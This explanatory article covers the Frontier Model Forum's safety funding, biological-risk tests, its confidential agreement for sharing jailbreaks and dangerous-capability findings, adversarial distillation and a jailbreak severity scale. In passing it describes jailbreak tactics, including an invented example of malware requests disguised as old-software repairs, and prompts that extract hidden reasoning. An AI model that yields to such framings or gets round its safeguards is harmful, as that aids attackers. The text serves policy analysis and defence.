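# The Frontier Model Forum and the sharing of safety findings between competing AI companies

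## What the Frontier Model Forum is, and what it funds and publishes

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that works on the safety and security of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members are competitors, but through the Forum they write common guidance, fund outside research and, since a March 2025 agreement, share findings about flaws and dangers in their models.

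A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available. The Frontier Model Forum's membership test, given on its *Our mission* page, is more exact. A model must outperform, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model can therefore qualify without being the most capable available. The Forum chose this broad definition to include more organizations with something to contribute. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), lawmakers instead set thresholds for the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used to train a model, at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York.

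Developers equip these models with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting past them. Rivals have a reason to share findings about both because their models tend to acquire the same abilities at about the same time. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave Congress several examples in June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) reports that the leading Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models at the start of that year all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. That April, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had completed every task in CyBench, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of its complex simulated networks.

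A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has probably also learned something about its rivals' current or upcoming models. Jailbreaks are less likely to carry over from one company's model to another's, because companies build their safeguards differently. But a company that hears of a jailbreak can at least try it on its own model before an attacker does.

### Founding, members and money

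The idea of a forum appeared in a government document before the Forum existed. In July 2023 seven companies (the four founders, Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection) made a voluntary agreement with the Biden administration, as Fortune (2023) reported. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the agreement's eight commitments. In one of them, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. This body "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards, but the companies did not promise to share any particular finding. They meant the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

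Days later, on July 26, the four founders announced the Forum. Their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, set out a wider program than the Forum follows today. It included support for AI applications against climate change and cancer, a public library of tests for frontier models, and an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum now has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and on advanced cyberattacks. Its mission no longer includes the applications work, and its current description of its governance includes an operating board of members' representatives but no advisory board.

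Meserole became executive director in October 2023 and had previously run the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to a biography from BBB National Programs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, all employees of the member firms, one from each. Four work in policy or public affairs.

The Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria that a company must meet to join. It must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record of safety, which means that it publicly acknowledges the risks of frontier models, publishes guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, supports outside research, and has review processes that may delay or suspend a launch. It must also intend to contribute, with at least three years of financial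 support. These criteria are mostly about having the right processes and documents, so a company could meet them without ever having held back a model.

In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That November the Forum released a scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026) covered on November 10 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The release, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes supporting quotes from executives at five of the six companies, all except Meta. Meta's absence alone is not evidence that it has left the Forum, since a company can skip a press release for many reasons.

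Member firms' fees fund the Forum, and the sums are small by the industry's standards. Operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure would be $500,000 per member if split evenly. The annual report gives spending only as percentages. If its charts follow the order of their captions, programs rose from 55% of spending in fiscal 2024 to 61% in fiscal 2025, administration fell from 42% to 35%, and development (usually fundraising, in a non-profit's accounts) rose from 3% to 4%.

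The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Such groups may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Whether it keeps to that policy depends on what counts as lobbying. When the Forum launched, Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who wrote a book on lobbying, told Fortune that any attempt by an organization to influence policymaking can be considered lobbying. By that standard, the Forum comes close to lobbying. It has filed five public comments on US government plans and drafts since 2024. In the June 2026 testimony, Meserole promised not to advocate specific policy measures, then urged policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law. These requests are mild, but a preference for the voluntary channels that companies already run is a policy position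 that suits the Forum's members.

### The AI Safety Fund

Most of the research money associated with the Forum is in the AI Safety Fund, which is separate from the Forum's operating budget. AI developers and philanthropists set up the fund in October 2023 to pay for independent research, especially into methods for testing frontier models. The donors are the Forum's four founding firms, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum gives the fund's size as $12 million in its annual report and as "$10 million+" on the *AI Safety Fund* page.

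The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants, which began in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The fund's administrators invited them instead of holding an open competition. Projects had to study deployed versions of frontier models, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This condition kept outside researchers from studying unreleased models, where a new dangerous ability would show up first.

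The second round was open and drew more than 100 proposals. In November 2025 the Forum awarded over $5.2 million to 11 of them, an average of about $470,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a varied set of projects. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting disguised protein threats, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

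The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, at first administered the AI Safety Fund independently. The fund's call for biosecurity proposals, *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, said that applicants would not be ruled out for holding critical views of the funders. In June 2025, between the two funding rounds, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund itself. Nothing in the list of grantees suggests favoritism, but without a separate administrator, an organization whose board consists of the AI companies' own staff now chooses who gets money to test those companies' models.

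The two rounds add up to a little over $9.2 million, but the Forum wrote in its annual report that it had allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund, and Meserole repeated the figure to Congress. The difference most likely comes from a laboratory study that the Forum financed together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. The Forum announced the study in June 2025, in *Latest from the FMF*, without giving a sum. The annual report also refers to "direct funding to grantees" alongside the fund, which is consistent with this explanation, but no published breakdown confirms it. About $2.8 million of the fund's $12 million would remain after the two rounds, before administrative costs, and the Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

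### Two tests for biological risk

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners completed in early 2025. It measures whether a model can work out why laboratory work with viruses has failed. Textbook knowledge about viruses is easy to find, but laboratory work fails for obscure reasons, and people normally need years of practice to diagnose them. A model with that skill could help a would-be attacker who has no experienced colleague to ask.

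The test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, many with original photographs and micrographs. The methods are dual-use, meaning that they can be used for both medicine and weapons. Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the researchers consulted virologists to make the problems as practical and as hard as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the questions as multi-select, meaning that several of the listed answers can be right at once, so guessing is unlikely to succeed.

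Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own declared areas of expertise, according to TIME's *New Lab Partner*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Models from two rival companies had thus passed the experts at about the same time, which makes it worthwhile for rivals to share safety findings.

It is harder to say how much danger those scores imply. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one of the more recent model reports to use it, treats a score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The question set also seems to have changed, since the Beam report counts 279 questions in the full version, 172 of which need images. There is better evidence that such knowledge reaches the people who use the models. *LLM Novice Uplift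 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

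All of that happened on a screen, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio also paid for a study in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Together the tasks modeled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants had AI models and half had only the internet. The funders had no authority over the design. In 2025 the Forum had promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results before publication. The board that authorized publication did include such experts, but it also included one representative from each of two funders, the Forum and Sentinel Bio.

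Somebody has to make that decision because findings of this kind can be an information hazard, meaning that spreading them could cause harm even though they are true. A detailed list of the questions on which a model gives good weapons advice is useful to attackers as well as safety teams. SecureBio therefore gave its dataset only to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

The same concern delayed the fund's other large benchmark. Nemesys Insights, a research firm, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons and organized them by the steps an attacker would have to take, so that a developer can see which step a model helps with most. In June 2025 the Forum described the dataset, the tool for running it and the accompanying papers as forthcoming, pending an information-hazard review. The papers came out that December. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in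 *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, explain how they broke the threat down into tasks and queries. A second paper, by Ackerman (2025) and eight co-authors, covers the writing of the prompts, and Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, cover their use on a model. The Forum's *Publications* page has no entry for a release of the prompts themselves, and outsiders cannot rerun the test from the papers alone.

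### The technical reports

The Forum's own publications focus more on what a company should do with test results than on running the tests. It has published 18 short issue briefs since October 2023 and five longer technical reports since April 2025. The technical reports cover capability assessments, risk taxonomy and thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and, in February 2026, advanced cyber risks.

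All five concern frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. When METR published a comparison of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in 2025, twelve developers had one, including all six Forum members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the structure the frameworks share. The company identifies the risks it takes most seriously. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, tests whether its models have reached it, and adds safeguards if a model could enable serious harm without them.

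The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) outlines current approaches, giving the Frontier Model Forum's members a common vocabulary and way of sorting risks. Setting thresholds is the hard part, and the report doesn't settle which baseline to use, which the Forum calls an open question that might benefit from harmonized practice across the industry. Suppose a company sets its threshold at "significantly helps a novice to make a biological weapon". It must still decide what to compare the model's help with. The laboratory trial in Cambridge compared AI users with people who had the internet. A company could instead compare its new model with the AI models already on the market, and the same model might then add almost nothing, because a rival's product gives similar help. With that baseline, each release makes the next one look safer. Two companies could therefore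 get identical test scores, follow the report faithfully and reach opposite decisions about whether to add safeguards.

The Forum's members are also still developing standard methods for assessing capabilities and ways to test experimentally whether safeguards work. They have yet to settle which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable, and the Forum concedes that industry cannot decide this without the public. Members have converged somewhat since 2024, and in May 2025 the Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about a core biological threshold. But agreeing on when closer scrutiny should begin still leaves each firm to choose its own tests and safeguards.

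Those choices have produced very different results. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI, one of the fund's second-round grantees, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which tested how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the jailbreak attempts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from the non-member xAI, were each jailbroken for under $300. Gemini 3.1 was already among the leading models at the start of the year, so its age may explain part of the gap. Still, Google's safeguards were weaker than those of its fellow members, even though it is a founding member and has published a framework. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that other developers already use, which suggests that competitors already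 have much of the knowledge that the weaker developers lack.

The Forum has no power to impose such a standard, but some of its founders may want a body with that power. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies were planning a separate organization modeled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, which can fine and expel its members.

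## How the information-sharing agreement works

The Forum relies on voluntary cooperation, including information sharing. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as the "ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge" among AI developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Each participant both contributes and receives information. The purpose is to learn and to prevent harm, so participants don't have to wait for an incident before sharing.

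Information sharing under the agreement differs from incident reporting, though people often confuse the two. In incident reporting, a company notifies a government body after an event that meets set criteria, usually within a deadline and because a law requires it. Information goes only from the company to the authority, and the purpose is oversight. Incident response differs from both because it takes place during the incident and aims to contain the damage. The affected company's technical, legal and security teams lead it, sometimes with help from outside consultants or government agencies, and who shares information with whom depends on the circumstances.

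If a company finds a jailbreak in its own tests and tells a rival about it, that is information sharing. If a criminal later uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital, the company's incident response might be to block the criminal's account and fix the flaw. It might also have to file an incident report.

The Frontier Model Forum handles only information sharing. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It argues that near misses and early warning signs mostly belong in voluntary channels, and that sharing a finding there should not trigger a duty to report it, because such a duty would lead companies to share less. That is plausible, but the position also suits companies that would rather not report.

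### The terms of the agreement

Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious uses of its models. To let members exchange confidential findings as well, the Forum worked with their experts and lawyers for about a year to define what members could share and set up legal protections. It announced the agreement on March 28, 2025, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

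All the members signed the agreement, but sharing is voluntary. In his testimony, Meserole called it a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the terms of membership. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not the full text.

Anything a member shares must relate to vulnerabilities, threats or capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A member could warn the others about a hacking group and the internet addresses it uses. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member might share test results showing that a model can help to make a biological weapon,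 carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. This category is probably the most commercially sensitive, since such results can reveal what an unreleased model can do.

The agreement is meant for severe risks specific to frontier AI. A chatbot that gives biased answers or bad financial advice would probably fall outside it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this narrow scope lets it bring together the teams that work on a particular problem, and that those teams are more likely to keep taking part if the information they receive is useful.

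The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information. They may use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, strengthen safeguards, look for weaknesses in their own systems and prepare for incidents. They may also use it in safety evaluations, safety research, internal safety policies and "safety-specific" model development. These uses leave some room for interpretation. Model development, for instance, includes generating artificial training data to correct known safety gaps, so one company's findings can directly affect how a rival trains its models. Most of the uses are explicitly restricted to safety and security, but safety research is described more loosely and includes enabling "independent capability and safety evaluations".

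### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, testers at company A discover that their model will write working malware if the user disguises the request as a repair job on old software. They save 200 conversations in which the trick worked. The trick is a jailbreak, so it belongs in the vulnerabilities category. Company A decides to share it with company B.

No public document describes how company A would make that decision, how quickly it would have to act, or whether it could share the finding with only some members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, describes the next step only in general terms, as a secure, confidential exchange supported by legal and technical infrastructure that protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law. It is unclear whether the Forum's staff see the conversations or remove commercial secrets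 from them.

Company B needs to know how urgent the finding is, and the Forum's jailbreak rating scheme could help. As Ferreira reported, the scheme grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly the technique works and how easy it is to deploy. The scheme may still change, since the Forum is accepting public comments until December 21.

Company B's safety team tries the trick on its own model and finds that it works there too. The team trains a filter on the 200 conversations and adds them to the tests it runs before each release. The agreement permits both uses because they improve safeguards and safety evaluations.

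But the conversations also contain long stretches of expert code written by company A's model. If company B's product engineers used that code to improve their own coding assistant, they would break the agreement, because making a product more capable is not a permitted use. Company B's sales staff would also break it if they told a bank that company A's model was easy to jailbreak.

No public document explains how company B would keep the conversations away from its product engineers, whether anyone could audit it, or what penalty it would face for misuse. Company A would have trouble detecting misuse on its own, because two hundred conversations are a tiny part of a modern model's training data and their effect on the finished product would be hard to trace.

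### What members have shared

The February 2026 progress update is the most specific public account of what members have shared under the agreement. In it, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in the categories the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". A repository is presumably a collection of jailbreaks that a company can run against its own models, which would be more useful than a written description. The mention of safety protocols suggests that members share fixes as well as problems.

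The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For example, a security tester and a thief might both ask how to exploit the same flaw in a bank's software, and a developer has to decide how much its model should tell them. The resources include documents on emerging practices for how models answer such prompts, and datasets for testing. The Forum planned to publish more about these resources later in 2026, but no title on its *Publications* page, whose latest entry is from July 31, matches them. It may have kept some private, since it also plans to distribute material that is too sensitive for general release.

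Later statements added little detail. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not describe any of them. In June, Meserole mentioned the channel to Congress but referred the committee to the February update for details.

None of these accounts includes the number of findings shared, the date a member shared one, or a named case in which one company's warning led another to fix its model. No one outside the Forum has publicly verified the improvements. The published record doesn't show whether members shared something every day or only a few times a year.

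The Forum has a good reason to keep the findings secret, because a working jailbreak is an information hazard. But this reason hardly applies to a yearly total of findings, or to the typical delay between finding a flaw and sharing it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) called for members to use the channel heavily and for the public to learn how much they use it. Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

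They also describe how important findings could fail to reach other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether the researcher may tell anyone except the first company. The others then depend on that company to share the finding, and the Forum's agreement lets it decide whether to do so.

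### Plans to include other companies and governments

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that it intended to try voluntary sharing with organizations outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also planned to set up further channels among industry, governments and others "as needed". The May brief still described both as work in progress. The Forum has not announced that either has begun, and the list of updates on its *FMF Information Sharing* page ends with that brief.

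The pilot could be especially useful to companies with weak safeguards, such as xAI. But each new participant makes a leak more likely, and the Frontier Model Forum stresses that sharing depends on trust. The Forum has not explained how it would choose participants for the pilot or whether they would have to sign the existing agreement.

Many developers also voluntarily share some information directly with US agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on when sensitive information that companies volunteer to an agency could become public. Until the rules are clearer, companies have a reason to be cautious about sharing with governments through the Forum too.

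### Sharing information about adversarial distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) is the most specific report of the channel in use. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is adversarial when someone gathers large numbers of a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms of use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods, the most urgent of which involve a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users, so a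 distiller writes prompts that get the model to write it out. The distiller then saves each question with its reasoning and answer, and trains another model on the collection. Another method is to have the model critique a piece of reasoning or explain how it would grade an answer.

Ordinary users make similar requests, so a single conversation proves little. A company has to look for patterns across many accounts, and its rivals may have seen other parts of the same campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, the same day as the Forum's paper, accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new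 model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic wrote that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which sometimes helped it identify who was responsible. It was also sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The post does not mention the Forum, so these exchanges may have taken place outside it.

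The security argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use the technique to advance their own AI, which hackers linked to their governments could use against the United States. If a developer releases the copied model openly, anyone can misuse it without getting past the original safeguards. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that some of the models Chinese companies are trying to copy could have military applications.

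The commercial argument is that American developers have spent enormous sums on their models and need customers to pay for access, while a distiller can train a similar model for much less. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the collaboration as an attempt to protect the companies' commercial edge while Chinese rivals erode their pricing power. Anthropic makes both the security and commercial arguments. In its post, it warns about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also complains that competitors can acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost. The campaigns it describes mostly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, all of which are commercially valuable, though coding ability can also help with cyberattacks.

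Threats is the best fit among the agreement's three categories. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so getting in through fraudulent accounts is plausibly unauthorized access. Details of those accounts would help other companies recognize the same actors. Prompts that extract hidden reasoning might also count as vulnerabilities, if hiding the reasoning is a safeguard. The categories fit less well when a customer opens an account honestly and breaks only the rule against training on the outputs, because that customer had permission to use the model and the model worked as intended.

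Adversarial distillation fits the agreement's categories more easily than its stated purpose. The Frontier Model Forum described the sharing as "narrowly scoped" and intended to manage key risks to national security and public safety. Sharing information about distillation therefore serves that purpose to the extent that the copied models are dangerous, and the published evidence for that is thin. Anthropic considers distilled models "unlikely" to retain safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum asserts that they learn little, if any, of the original's safety training. Neither document includes a test of a distilled model. It is plausible that copies would lose safeguards, especially since some are filters outside the model, but a company that copies a model can also add its own.

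The permitted uses do not separate the two motives either. Members may use shared information to detect unauthorized access for safety and security purposes, but not to set prices. Yet blocking a distiller's accounts can both stop an unsafe copy and hold back a cheaper competitor. The motives would be easier to tell apart if an American startup distilled a member's model and then added strong safeguards. The member would suffer the same commercial loss but have much less reason to treat the startup as a threat to public safety.

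It is also unclear whether the three companies are acting under the March 2025 agreement or a separate arrangement through the Forum. When Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, he added in a footnote that clarity about adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable". But he did not tell Congress that members were using the channel against distillation.

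## Whether private sharing can replace public disclosure

The public sees almost nothing of what companies share through the Forum. The argument for this secrecy is that publishing some findings would help attackers, and that companies share less when sharing brings penalties or embarrassment. A confidential channel should therefore get more information to the people who can act on it. Each of these points has some truth, but together they support delaying publication more than keeping findings secret permanently.

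### The argument for private channels

Attackers want this kind of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training members to jailbreak AI models for help troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, experts review everything the Forum plans to publish on AI and cyber threats, because such papers can create security risks.

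The company with the flaw often decides whether the flaw is too dangerous to publish. The most dangerous jailbreaks are also the most embarrassing, so outsiders can't tell which motive kept a finding secret. After a fix, most of the danger is gone but the embarrassment remains. Anthropic's bounty program for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. A fixed jailbreak may still work on a rival's model, which is a reason to withhold the prompts but a much weaker reason to hide that the flaw existed.

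The claim that companies share less when they fear the consequences is also plausible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a developer who documents its model's risks may be creating evidence for a future negligence case. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain this, but so could an understaffed safety team.

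A confidential channel removes only part of that fear, since a warning to a rival is still a written record. Outside pressure can also make companies more open. After the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the company opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why this program is so much less restrictive than the one for CBRN weapons. They may be overstating the role of pressure, since a software maker can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model exposes, but nobody can recall a published weapons recipe. Still, Anthropic evidently decided that it could safely accept public disclosure in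 at least one dangerous field.

The Forum's six members can act on a safety finding, but so can developers outside the Forum, companies whose software a jailbroken model could attack, and independent researchers. If members share findings only with each other, these other groups get no warning. Researchers also can't build on work they have never seen, or check whether a company's tests were any good. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already give details of their evaluations to outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. But testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure, and more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

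People who work on AI safety have had a similar argument online about safety research that companies don't publish. One reply was that the Forum exists partly to solve this problem, because a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing with rivals when they would not approve publication. A skeptic answered that some industry bodies are little more than publicity while others are powerful and independent, and asked how many staff the Forum has and whom they answer to. The writer who had urged readers to support the Forum conceded that this appeal went too far without independent evidence that the Forum works, especially since the full agreement isn't public.

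Cybersecurity has long combined private warnings with public disclosure. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center has collected reports of software flaws, worked with all the affected companies on fixes, and published advisories once the fixes were out. Researchers traditionally kept flaws from the public for a few months but could still warn affected parties during that time. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports of AI flaws into the center's process, though it relies on AI companies choosing to take part.

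### The Forum's reporting tiers

The Forum has its own middle position, at least for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published ten days before it announced the sharing agreement, sorts the information from a safety evaluation into three tiers. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the Forum.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there | Example of a result |
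|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations | OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for getting the best performance from a model | A breakdown of which steps in making a bacterial weapon a model helps with most |
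| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | A prompt that gets a named model to give instructions it should refuse |

Information can move between tiers. A company would normally publish an overall finding, but the Forum advises against it if the finding confirms a specific new biological threat. A vulnerability can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it or after a preset time (the Forum's example is 12 months). The bounty programs' non-disclosure agreements have no such time limit.

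The tiers treat reassuring and alarming results differently. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more transparency when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Withholding the details is a sensible way to limit hazards, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. If a company says its model is dangerous but adequately safeguarded, it is asking readers to take both claims on trust.

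Even the reassuring claims may be hard to check. A low score means little if the testers made little effort to bring out the model's abilities, for instance by giving it no tools or extra training. The Forum put details of these techniques in the second tier. Many experts thought companies should publish them, but the Forum didn't find enough consensus for that. It suggested companies might at least publish how many hours they spent on them.

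The tiers also fit awkwardly with the sharing agreement. The second tier's trusted networks include other AI developers, but specific vulnerabilities are in the third tier, which is for information too risky even for those networks. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, and members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The brief's exception for anyone whose decisions depend on the information is the most likely way to reconcile the two, since a rival whose model might have the same flaw would seem to qualify.

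### Fable 5 and the jailbreak rating framework

Companies can decide more easily how widely to share a jailbreak if they agree on how serious it is. They had no common scale for severity when the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a post in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers had allegedly found a way past the model's safeguards, and the government responded with export controls. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so this is a rare public case of one member reportedly finding a serious flaw in another's model.

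It is unclear how the finding reached the government. Amazon might have told Anthropic first, through the Forum or directly, or it might have gone straight to officials. In a July post published after the model's return, Anthropic described its cyber safeguards at length but didn't explain how officials learned of the finding. The Forum's agreement probably wouldn't have stopped Amazon from telling the government, because the agreement's published limits apply to companies that receive information, and Amazon made the finding itself. Either Amazon, a Forum member, bypassed the Forum for one of the year's most consequential findings, or it warned Anthropic through the Forum first and the matter still went beyond the two companies.

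The July post also contained a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported, the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks. It has four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
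- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

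Anthropic's worked example involves Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial, and the severity level would have reflected it. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the gain would be 0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw, and the severity level would be CJS-0.

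Measuring against existing tools is reasonable, but it means that a jailbreak's rating can fall simply because rival models have become more capable. The discoverability measure gives a technique the full score if it is already public and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Two identical jailbreaks can therefore have different ratings because one researcher signed a non-disclosure agreement and the other posted on social media. These ratings are a fair estimate of the immediate danger, provided that no attacker finds the confidential technique independently, but they also make a flaw look less serious when it is kept quiet.

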